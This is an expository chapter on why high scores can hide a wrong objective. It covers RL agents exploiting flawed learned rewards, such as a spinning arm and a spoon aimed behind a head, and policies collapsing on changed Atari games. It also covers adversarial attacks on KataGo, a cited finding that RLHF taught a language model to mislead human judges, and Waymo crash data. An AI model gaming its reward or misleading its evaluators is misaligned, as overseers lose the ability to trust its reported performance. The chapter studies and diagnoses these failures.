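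## Experiments in which high scores and good behaviour came apart

MinSubFI trains a policy to dominate its demonstrations, so its results show how closely dominance corresponds to success. Shah and colleagues ran it on simulated tasks with known scoring rules and reported each policy's relative acceptance rate and true return. Several policies did extremely well on one measure and terribly on the other.

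### Two scores for the same policies

The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart (cartpole), landing a spacecraft between two flags (lunar lander), and making three simulated robots (the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker and the halfcheetah) move forward. For each task, the researchers collected 100 demonstrations from an imperfectly trained program. They compared five variants of MinSubFI with five other methods, including behavioural cloning, T-REX and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL trains a second network to distinguish the policy's actions from the demonstrator's, and rewards the policy for actions that this network classifies as the demonstrator's.

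Five tasks and ten methods give 50 results. In 28 of them, the policy dominates demonstrations more often than the demonstrations dominate each other, and 24 of these 28 policies also earn more than the average held-out demonstration. Only 11 of the other 22 do. A high acceptance rate is therefore a good sign, although 23 of the 28 come from variants of a single method. These are the clearest disagreements, with two results for comparison:

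| Task | Method | Relative acceptance rate | True return | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | MinSubFI, learned features | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Lunar lander | MinSubFI, online | 1.03 | 268 | 113 |
| Lunar lander | GAIL | 0.00 | 256 | 113 |
| Hopper | GAIL | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Hopper | MinSubFI, online | 1.63 | 1,470 | 858 |
| Hopper | T-REX with cost features | 0.00 | 2,657 | 858 |
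| Walker | Behavioural cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |
| Cartpole | T-REX | 0.04 | 199 | 116 |

The paper gives only relative rates, but these put upper limits on the absolute ones. GAIL can't dominate more than 100% of the hopper demonstrations, so its relative rate of 6.40 means that those demonstrations dominate each other at most 16% of the time. If every method faced the same demonstrations, the online variant, with a relative rate of 1.63, dominates at most about 25% of them. The same calculation for the walker, where the online variant's relative rate is 1.44, gives at most about 16%. In both tasks, the online variant dominates more demonstrations than a typical demonstration does, but far fewer than most of them.

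### The lunar lander

On the lunar lander task, the variant of MinSubFI that learns its own cost features has the highest acceptance rate of all ten methods, but its average return of −269 is below the −196 scored by the worst of the 100 demonstrations.

The paper doesn't comment on this result. It is more likely a real failure than a misprinted minus sign, because this variant's returns had a standard deviation of 153, compared with 1 or less for the other four variants, and it averaged −487 when it learned from human pilots. A misprint is still conceivable, because the other four all scored between 266 and 268.

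The scoring rules suggest how a bad lander could dominate good demonstrations. In the standard version of the game, a lander earns 100 points for coming to rest and loses 100 for crashing or drifting off the screen. Most of the remaining score depends on how much closer to the target, slower and more upright the lander is at the end than at the start. The cost features are squared position, speed and tilt, summed over the whole flight, and none of them measures how the flight ended.

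Summing over the flight also favours short flights. Suppose a lander starts 10 units above the ground and drops 2 units per step. It crashes after five steps, with a summed squared height of 220 and a summed squared speed of 20. A gentle descent at 1 unit per step has totals of 385 and 10, so the crash doesn't dominate it. But if the pilot first bobs up and down by one unit for ten steps, the totals for the safe landing rise to 1,490 and 20, and the crash is then no worse on either feature.

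This explanation is an inference. Shah and colleagues saw policies end episodes early to reduce cost, but they describe this for training that started from a random policy. In their main experiments, they started training from the offline version of MinSubFI, which already landed well, with a return of 268. If the variant with learned features also started from that policy, further training made a competent lander much worse.

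Training on the learned features produced a policy with a low return. The acceptance rate didn't reveal the problem because the researchers calculated it from the listed features, which were incomplete. The online variant trained on those listed features and kept its return of 268, so incomplete features don't always lead to bad behaviour. Starting from a policy that could already land may have protected it.

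Shah and colleagues read the high acceptance rates of the learned-feature variant as some evidence that a learner doesn't need to know the demonstrator's cost features, though they acknowledge that a formal guarantee may be impossible. The walker results support this reading, since the variant earned a return of 2,592, the best of any method. The lander results are a reason for caution, because the worst of the five MinSubFI variants had the highest acceptance rate.

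### The hopper and the walker

GAIL's hopper policy has a relative acceptance rate of 6.40 but earns only 70% of the average demonstration's return. On the walker, the behavioural clone has the highest acceptance rate in the comparison but earns 59% of the average demonstration's return. Shah and colleagues note that GAIL's acceptance rates don't lead to higher returns, but they don't explain why.

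Run length could again be responsible. These robots earn reward at every step for moving forward and staying in a healthy posture, so a longer run usually has a higher return. It also has higher summed costs, because every step adds to features such as the effort of moving the joints. A robot that falls early can therefore dominate one that keeps going.

Other results in the same tables don't fit this explanation. AIRL, a method related to GAIL, produced a hopper policy with a return of 11, and T-REX produced a walker policy with a return of 20. Robots with returns this low probably fell almost immediately. If short runs were enough for dominance, these policies should have dominated nearly every demonstration, but their acceptance rates were 0.02 and 0.00. Shah and colleagues have a correction that penalizes short runs, which could explain the low rates, but they don't say whether they applied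 it when calculating them.

The speed features provide another possible explanation. The real reward rises with the robot's speed, but one of the listed costs falls along an S-shaped curve that flattens out at high speed. With a standard S-shaped curve, a robot moving steadily at 1.5 units per step has a speed cost of 0.18 per step. A robot that alternates between 0 and 4 has an average cost of 0.26, even though it averages 2 units per step. The slower robot therefore has a lower speed cost but earns less reward for moving forward. A hopping robot speeds up and slows down with every jump, so this effect could matter.

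The published numbers are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or whether both contribute. Episode lengths and separate results for each feature would help. Neither GAIL nor the clone trains on cost features, so under either explanation the problem is the mismatch between the features and the reward, not a failure of either method to meet its training objective.

### High returns without dominance

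A policy can also earn a high return without dominating any demonstrations. On the hopper task, Shah and colleagues gave a version of T-REX the same cost features as MinSubFI, and it learned their weights from ranked demonstrations. Its return was 2,657, about three times the demonstration average and higher than any other method's, but its acceptance rate was 0.00.

Shah and colleagues argue that aggressive optimisation of an estimated cost often concentrates on one or a few features and lets the others reach unacceptable values. That may have happened here, but the zero could also be explained by the long run needed for a high return. However efficiently it moves, a robot that keeps going will use more total effort than one that fell early in a demonstration. If that is the explanation, the test is flawed because it penalises the robot for keeping going.

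The argument is more convincing for the cartpole. T-REX kept the pole up for almost the maximum of 200 steps, but it moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrations did. The online variant of MinSubFI kept the pole up for just as long and had an acceptance rate of 2.64, compared with 0.04 for T-REX. The average held-out demonstration lasted 116 steps, so a policy that runs for 200 steps must average only 58% of the demonstration's cost per step to match its total cost. MinSubFI shows that a policy can be this steady, so the length of the run alone doesn't explain T-REX's low acceptance rate.

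The true return counts only the steps before the pole falls, so it doesn't reflect the cart's sideways movement. T-REX did almost perfectly if only the pole matters. But if the cart also has to stay near its starting point, the true return leaves out something people want, and the acceptance rate is the better measure.

Shah and colleagues expect dominance to improve the true return only when the listed features can approximate that return. They also consider a single fixed reward for all demonstrations a strong assumption, since their method allows each demonstrator to have different standards. This is a reasonable defence of a policy that gives up some return to satisfy more people, but it doesn't explain why anyone who wanted the lander to land would accept a score of −269.

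#### Learning from human pilots

The demonstrations in these comparisons came from programs. For the lunar lander, the researchers also recorded non-expert human players using a game controller. The players' returns ranged from −419 to 303, and the held-out recordings averaged 173.

The online variant of MinSubFI averaged 193, which was 20 points above the human average and the only result to exceed it. The other four variants scored between −487 and 6, and the five other methods scored between −569 and −75. The 20-point difference is small compared with the human recordings' standard deviation of 118. Shah and colleagues report no acceptance rates for this experiment, so it doesn't show how often the policy dominated people.

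The offline variant scored 268 after learning from a program and −25 after learning from people. Both versions used the same kind of features, which suggests that the main problem was training. Shah and colleagues note that human demonstrations are harder to learn from because they often contain several distinct styles and irregular errors.

### Learned rewards that pass their test

The lander's cost features did not include how the flight ended. A learned reward can also fail when its inputs contain all the necessary information. Tien and colleagues showed this in three simulated tasks: moving the end of a robot arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

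The researchers first trained an expert policy on each task's true reward, then added different amounts of noise to its actions to produce trajectories of varying quality. They paired trajectories and used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. They then trained a network to learn a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, much as in T-REX. After testing the learned reward on held-out comparisons, they trained a policy to maximise it.

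| Task | Held-out comparisons the learned reward got right | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards were more than 90% accurate, but two of the three resulting policies almost always failed. Even some rewards with over 99% accuracy produced poor policies.

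#### What the robots did

In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast instead of reaching for the target. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But it also rewarded the speed of one joint, so a folded arm that spun fast enough ranked above one that reached the target.

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Almost all of the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where moving the spoon closer to the mouth also moves it further back. Suppose the spoon starts 20 centimetres in front of the mouth. As it moves to the mouth, its distance from the mouth and its position on the front-to-back line both fall from 20 to 0. If it continues for another 10 centimetres, the distance rises to 10 but the position falls to −10. A reward for reducing the position is therefore higher when the spoon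 is behind the head than when it is in the mouth.

The itch-scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tip near the itch. Its learned reward put too much weight on the movement of two joints and did not distinguish distance from position.

#### Finding the fault

Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies, which ruled out the possibility that success rates were low because a weak training algorithm had failed to find high-scoring behaviour. In Reacher, the spinning policy scored 45.0 and the successful policy 3.4, although their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6, where higher is better. The learned reward also scored the worse policy higher in the other two tasks. Better optimisation would probably have made the behaviour worse, because the algorithm was already finding behaviour that the learned reward scored highly.

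Limited data and overfitting are also poor explanations, since the reward was about as accurate on held-out comparisons as on training ones. The held-out trajectories came from the same noisy experts, so they had the same gaps, and few if any showed a spoon behind someone's head. The test showed that the reward could rank trajectories like those it had learned from, but the trained policy produced a different kind.

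The network's inputs made this easier. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's actions, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed all such distracting inputs, the policy performed much better, and its performance fell almost linearly as they restored more of them. Removing the inputs improved accuracy on held-out comparisons only slightly. Across their experiments, accuracy was not strongly related to policy performance, and it sometimes rose while performance fell.

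The objective was therefore wrong in all three tasks, even though the inputs included everything important. The training data did not distinguish the real goal from things that usually accompany it, and the held-out test could not detect the mistake. All the comparisons came from a known reward, so human confusion or inconsistency can't explain the result. The experiment doesn't measure how often learned rewards fail in general, because Tien and colleagues chose tasks in which they had seen this problem.

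### Easier games, lower scores

A policy can also learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which an agent pursues an incorrect goal, as when a program learns to run right instead of to collect the coin.

Blüml and colleagues looked for such failures in Atari games, where programs had already exceeded human scores. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 200 changes to the games that work by altering values in the emulated console's memory during play. Most of the changes make the game easier or affect only its appearance. They took policies trained on the original games and tested them on the changed versions without further training.

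They also recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. The table shows average scores before and after the change for people and for policies trained with three standard methods, PPO, DQN and IMPALA.

| Game and change | People | PPO | DQN | IMPALA |
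|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent stops moving when the ball approaches the player | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's character is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
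| Ms Pacman: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the traffic was stopped, people doubled their score, but the DQN policy no longer crossed. In Boxing, a nearly perfect player did no better than its opponent after a colour change.

To compare games with different scales, Blüml and colleagues calculate the change relative to random play:

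$$\text{performance change} = \frac{(M_{\text{changed}} - R_{\text{changed}}) - (M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}})}{\left|M_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{original}}\right|},$$

where $M$ is the player's score and $R$ is the score from random play. Random play scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. The PPO policy's lead over random play therefore fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. People's lead rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of +55%. Although people were far worse than the policy in the original game, they were slightly better in the changed one.

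#### How strong the comparison is

People improved in most of the 15 games in the study. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms Pacman. Blüml and colleagues suggest that fatigue or a memorised safe route could explain the drop in Ms Pacman. The policies' performance dropped much more than people's in both games.

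People also had some advantages over the policies. They always played the original game first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the changed version, and they could keep learning while they played, whereas the policies were fixed. One example of the study's instructions also describes the coming change, which no policy was given. These differences probably account for some of the human gains, but they can't explain why policies did much worse when a game became easier.

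Some changes also made points easier to earn. In the changed version of Asterix, random play scored 2,063 instead of 219, so a higher score there is weak evidence that a player adapted.

Some policies held up better than others. Those trained with IMPALA still averaged above expert human scores across the changed games, although they lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15 games in the human study. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's way of collecting data and updating the policy may have helped, but they didn't isolate the cause. The paper's title declares such agents not even close to human intelligence, which is a much broader claim than the experiment tested. The experiment measured how well agents adapted to particular changes without retraining, and the drops in performance are large enough to show that a superhuman score doesn't guarantee this ability.

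#### Different faults in different games

In Pong, the original opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier research cited by Blüml and colleagues found that policies rely on this paddle to decide where to move. The game's score was a sound objective, but the training was flawed because a policy never had to follow the ball rather than the opponent's paddle.

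Kangaroo is different because its objective is part of the problem. The player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her child, but she also earns points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues point out that policies put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the child. Removing the monkeys takes away points the policy had learned to pursue, leaving only the fruit and the rescue. A score of 13,525 in the original game was a real achievement under its rules, but it was very little evidence that the policy could complete the rescue.

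The Boxing result suggests that the failure comes from the policy's inputs. Policies that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels are largely unaffected by changes of colour, but most still fail when the gameplay changes. The best of these, which makes decisions using a tree of simple rules, lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. Object descriptions therefore prevent some failures, but others come from how the policy learned to use its inputs.

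In all of these games, testing on the original version would not have revealed the problem, because the policies got their scores under the same conditions they were trained in.

### Opponents that look for a weakness

Blüml and colleagues chose their changes by hand, but a program can also search for situations in which a strong policy fails. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to defeat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by ordinary standards. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to recognise in time. Human experts could learn and use the strategy too. KataGo's objective, winning the game, was correct. The weakness came from its training,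 which was mostly against itself and rarely required it to defend such positions. Its rating against ordinary opponents did not reveal the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy.

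## Checks that can expose a wrong objective behind a high score

The attack on KataGo was easy to recognise as a success because everyone agrees who has won a game of Go. A wrong objective is harder to find because the score that would normally reveal a failure is itself faulty. The robot-arm policy that has two near misses with the vase scores well on time and jerk, and scoring another thousand runs the same way would only confirm that. To expose the fault, an engineer needs information that the objective didn't use.

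### Measurements kept out of training

The simplest check is to score the policy on quantities that were not used in its training. For the robot arm, these could be the number of near misses, the force on the cup and whether the cup ends up upright.

Adding measures to the list tends to lower the percentile, so a fall alone is weak evidence of a wrong objective. The engineer should also recompute how often people dominate each other. Adding near misses lowers the policy's percentile but not the human rate, so the policy gave up something that the people kept. If both rates had fallen in proportion, the longer list might just have made dominance harder for everyone.

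A new measurement is a weak check if it misses the same thing as the old ones. The lunar lander that Shah and colleagues trained on learned features also did well on the hand-written features, and only its true return revealed the wrong objective.

Held-out measurements also become less reliable when they are used repeatedly to choose among policies. Suppose an engineer trains 20 policies, each of which has a near miss in 10% of its runs, and tests each one 20 times. The probability that at least one policy has no near misses in its tests is about 93%. If the engineer picks that policy, its result is due to luck, and only fresh runs will show its true rate. More testing also won't reveal a problem in a quantity that nobody thought to measure.

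### Crashes per mile

Measuring real consequences is a stronger test than adding features, and driving has some of the best public data on real consequences. Waymo operates robotaxis without a human driver in several American cities. The evidence on their safety is crash rates, not superhuman percentiles, and it covers a whole commercial system rather than a policy trained only on demonstrations. Crash rates are still a useful check because people care about crashes directly, whatever objective the system was trained to optimize.

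Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo made these comparisons using a method from its peer-reviewed work. The latest such study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into eleven types.

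The main difficulty is that people and companies report different things. Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), dealt with this by reading the incident reports. Removing duplicates, incidents on private property and cases where the automation was off left 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. They kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

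According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had travelled about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, compared with about 4 for people driving in the same places. Given chance variation alone in a count of 64, the reduction in crash rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

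| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes compared | Those with any injury | Those a person would report to the police |
| Allowance for unreported human crashes | Assumes 32% of injury crashes go unreported | Leaves out minor robotaxi crashes |
| Human driving compared | Same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most | Same urban areas, unweighted |
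| Overall reduction | 82% | 68% |
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

Neither comparison includes freeways. The two agree closely on injury crashes, for which IIHS reports an 81% reduction. But San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities in one column and the smallest in the other. The outcomes, periods and baselines all differ, and the published totals don't show how much each contributes to the disagreement, so the city-level figures need more caution than the overall result.

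Another check is to test how much the result depends on a single choice. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56. Waymo's rate would then be 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%, so the conclusion that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers doesn't depend on the allowance.

The types of crash provide another check. A car could avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit it, and still score well on some measures. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. With both rates lower, there is no sign that the cars merely moved the harm to the drivers behind them.

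#### What critics say about the comparison

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected objections from independent researchers before the IIHS study came out. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan complained that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that Waymo controlled what it released. The IIHS study partly addresses his complaint because it comes from outside the company and uses federally required reports, but it still relies on Waymo for the mileage.

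Liu also objected that the cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the human data makes the comparison fairer, but it means that neither comparison covers freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Another objection is that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon estimated that a robotaxi would do a third as much harm to its occupants as an ordinary taxi, because it carries half a person on average and the taxi carries one and a half. This could account for part of the reduction in injuries, but occupancy can't explain why Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

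Deaths are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. When Zipper wrote, the cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles and weren't directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles. At that rate, a fleet as safe as the average driver would average 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and would have two or more almost half the time. Koopman estimated that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

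A crash rate also pools different versions of the software, which is why Koopman proposed restarting the count after each major update. It reflects help from remote staff, so it measures the software and the staff together. It is also an incomplete measure of what people want. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and during a power cut in San Francisco many of them stopped and blocked major intersections. Neither behavior adds to the crash rate unless it causes a crash.

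### Asking the demonstrators

If a policy dominates someone's demonstration and the feature list is right, that person should like the policy's version at least as much as their own. To test this, an experimenter could show demonstrators both replays side by side, in random order and without labels, and ask which they prefer. Labels could bias their answers because people may favour their own work or distrust a machine's.

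Suppose 20 people each judge ten pairs in which the policy dominates their demonstration by a wide margin. Repeated pairs suggest that people pick the one they like less about 10% of the time, so about 20 of the 200 choices should favour the demonstration. If 60 do, something else is wrong, and the replays may show what it is. For example, the cursor might have crossed the menu in most of the extra 40.

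Shah and colleagues calculate acceptance rates by comparing cost features, not by asking people. They leave for future work tests in settings where acceptability is subjective. Asking people takes fairly little effort for short tasks like these, and it can reveal a missing feature before anyone can name it.

Blind comparison fails when people can't see or understand what makes one behaviour better. A weak chess player may mistake a strong sacrifice for a blunder. For one of the Atari games, the crowd workers' majority verdicts were not much better than guessing. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training on human approval made a language model's wrong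 answers more convincing to people with limited time to check them.

These failures are most likely when a policy is much better than its judges, which is also when a superhuman claim is most interesting. People can still judge the results. A weak player who can't assess the sacrifice can see who won, and someone who can't follow the robot hand's movements can check whether it is holding the object. But people can't judge the results this way when the consequences take years to appear or when nobody can tell what caused them.

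### Changing the conditions

Features that always vary together in the recordings can vary separately in other settings. In the earlier example, the second feature was always twice the first, so the weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all gave a cost of five times the first feature. If an engineer changes the task so that the two features are equal, the same weights give costs of five, four and three times the first feature. People's choices in the changed task can then help distinguish between the weights.

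Useful changes to a test separate two specific features that otherwise occur together. Moving the coin separates it from the right-hand edge, and starting the spoon behind the head in some trials of the feeding task separates distance from position. A thousand new levels with the coin still on the right would test many other skills but would not show whether the policy pursues the coin or the edge.

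A policy may fail in the changed task because the objective rewards the bad behaviour, or because the policy learned a shortcut despite a sound objective. These causes need different repairs. Scoring the failed behaviour and a successful one under the same objective shows which cause applies. Tien and colleagues' learned reward scored the spinning arm above the arm that reached the target, so the reward was at fault. In Freeway, a chicken that no longer crosses the road earns no points, so the game's score was sound and the policy was at fault.

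For a policy trained on subdominance, the engineer can recompute the percentile in the new conditions, using new human demonstrations. If the policy visibly fails but its percentile is still high, the features are wrong. If the percentile falls too, the features at least reflect the failure.

Shah and colleagues kept the task the same but removed the best or worst 10% to 40% of the demonstrations and trained again. As the demonstrations got worse, online MinSubFI generally earned higher true returns than T-REX, except on the halfcheetah. This test shows how much a method depends on good demonstrations. It isn't designed to find a missing feature, because every run used the same feature list.

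### Comparing two rewards directly

These checks all require observing a policy. A researcher who knows the true reward can instead measure how far a learned reward is from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this called EPIC, which ignores differences that don't change behaviour. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can differ everywhere and still lead to the same behaviour.

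The first step removes potential shaping, the bonuses that cancel out over a trajectory. It replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \lambda R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the discount factor and the researcher draws the states $S$ and $S'$ and the action $A$ at random from fixed distributions. If two rewards differ only by shaping, this step makes them equal. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it into a distance:

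$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1, R_2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Gleave and colleagues calculate the distance between two reward functions from the correlation between their rewards, which ignores scale. The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. They proved that a small distance limits how much true return a policy can lose by optimising the wrong reward, and they found in simulations that the distance predicted the performance of trained policies.

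The distance depends on which transitions the researcher includes. The learned reward in the earlier example is correct except in one situation, where it is too high by 10. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to that situation, and neither reward needs adjusting for shaping. The distance is then 0.15 if the situation makes up 0.1% of the transitions, as it did for people, and 0.63 if it makes up half of them, as it did for the trained policy. Using only transitions from demonstrations can therefore make a dangerous reward look nearly right.

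Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances that also account for the environment's dynamics. They proved that the worst possible loss is small when the distance is small, and that a large loss is possible when the distance is large. But because these distances depend on the dynamics, the result is tied to one environment. On the shelf where a pushed cup tips over half the time, swapping the true reward's values for upright and tipped over gives a reward at a STARC distance of zero from the original. That swapped reward is badly wrong on the shelf where the cup always tips over.

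A larger limitation is that both distances require the true reward, which engineers who need to learn a reward don't have. The distances are therefore most useful for testing a learning method on tasks with known rewards. An engineer without the true reward can still learn two rewards from separate halves of the data and measure the distance between them. A large distance means that at least one is wrong, but a small distance is only weak evidence that they are right, since both halves of the feeding data would have shown the spoon coming from the front.

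### A short exam for a learned cost

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of questions that would show whether a program's goals match a person's. In the simplest case, the person and the program both score options with weighted sums of the same known features. For each question, the program picks the better of two options, and each correct answer rules out some of the weights it could be using.

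Suppose the arm can perform five movements, with scores for time and jerk of (5, 4), (4, 9), (8, 3), (9, 9) and (7, 7), where lower is better, and the engineer wants the first. Two comparisons are enough to check that the program will choose it. If the program ranks (5, 4) above (4, 9), it can't weight time more than five times as heavily as jerk. If it ranks (5, 4) above (8, 3), it can't weight jerk more than three times as heavily as time. The other two movements don't need checking, because (5, 4) dominates both and so ranks above them under any positive weights.

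Brown, Schneider and colleagues tried such tests on small grid worlds and a simulated driving task. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can cover infinitely many environments. The guarantee assumes that the program acts on the same goals it uses to answer, and that the features are complete. A program that gives no weight to near misses answers both questions about the arm correctly, because neither involves the vase.

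### Planning when the weights are uncertain

When the checks leave several objectives standing, the engineer doesn't have to choose one. The policy can take all of them into account. Let $W$ be the set of weights that fit everything known so far, and let $\xi_0$ be a movement that people already accept. A cautious planner looks for the movement that achieves

$$\max_\xi \; \min_{w \in W} \; \big(\text{cost}_w(\xi_0) - \text{cost}_w(\xi)\big).$$

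In the example of the arm that could hurl itself at the cup, the ranking was consistent with weighting time either 10 or 20 times as heavily as jerk. Take A's movement, at (4, 9), as the accepted one. Hurling, at (2, 40), costs 11 more than A under the first weighting and 9 less under the second, so the planner rejects it. A movement at (3.8, 10) costs less than A under both, by 1 and by 3, so the planner would choose it even though it doesn't dominate A, because its jerk is higher. If $W$ contained all non-negative weights, a movement would have to dominate A to be safe by this standard, so requiring dominance is the most cautious version of the same idea.

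*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of caution to hand-written rewards. It treats the written reward as evidence only about what its designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer writes a reward for crossing grass and dirt, and the robot later encounters lava. Any reward value for lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the true value remains uncertain, and a cautious planner goes around the lava. In simulations, this planner entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally.

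Bayesian methods give each possible reward a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this for Atari games, using ranked demonstrations, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020). They could draw 100,000 plausible rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. An engineer can then check how a policy performs under the least favourable 5% of those rewards. A policy that scores high on average but very poorly in that 5% depends on the reward being right. Brown, Coleman and colleagues suggest using this comparison to detect policies that exploit errors in a learned reward.

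A cautious planner can reject a policy that is actually better. Suppose near misses are on the list, but their weight could be anything from 0 to 10. The careful policy, at 6 on time and 5 on jerk, has a total penalty of 11 when both have a weight of 1. The careless policy's penalty is between 9 and 29, depending on the weight of near misses, so the planner keeps the careful one. If near misses turn out not to matter, that choice is worse by 2 units. The more objectives the planner has to satisfy, the fewer improvements remain. And if near misses are not on the list, no objective in $W$ penalizes them, so caution doesn't help.

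### Learning the features that are missing

One remedy for an incomplete list is to build more features from the data. In all their experiments, Shah and colleagues add the products of the listed features, so that being fast and tilted at the same moment can count separately from being fast and being tilted. In the variant with learned features, a network builds features from recordings labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

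Labelling recordings as acceptable or unacceptable can capture requirements the engineer left out. If the menu stays closed in all the acceptable recordings but is opened in the unacceptable ones, the network can learn a feature that penalises opening it, even if nobody has written down that rule. The labels also indicate whether more of a feature is better or worse, which dominance otherwise requires the engineer to know.

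But the network can only learn features from what the recordings contain. If the software logged the arm's joints and not the position of the vase, training can't produce a feature for near misses. Even with the vase's position in the data, the network needs examples of near misses, and the five people had none. Someone would have to stage some, perhaps in a simulator, and label them unacceptable. With only a few examples, the network might instead learn to avoid the left side of the table because the vase always stood there. Learned features therefore need the same tests in changed conditions as learned rewards.

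### Staying close to trusted behaviour

A limit on how far the policy may depart from people's behaviour can protect things that are on nobody's list. Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of departure, $\chi^2$, compares how a policy and a trusted base policy distribute their time across situations and actions. Take any quantity $g$ that depends on the situation and the action, whether or not anyone has measured it, and let $\sigma_g$ be its standard deviation under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

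$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}[g]\big| \;\le\; \sigma_g \sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

If $\chi^2$ is at most 0.25, the average of $g$ can change by at most half a standard deviation. If $g$ counts near misses with the vase and people never come close to it, $\sigma_g$ is zero, so the policy can't have any near misses either. This holds even if neither the engineer nor the learner knows that the vase exists.

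Laidlaw and colleagues applied this by subtracting a penalty for departure during training. Their penalty is based on $\chi^2$, whereas the usual one in language-model training compares only the probabilities of actions at each step. In four settings, including language-model training, their penalty was better than the usual one at preventing policies from exploiting a flawed objective.

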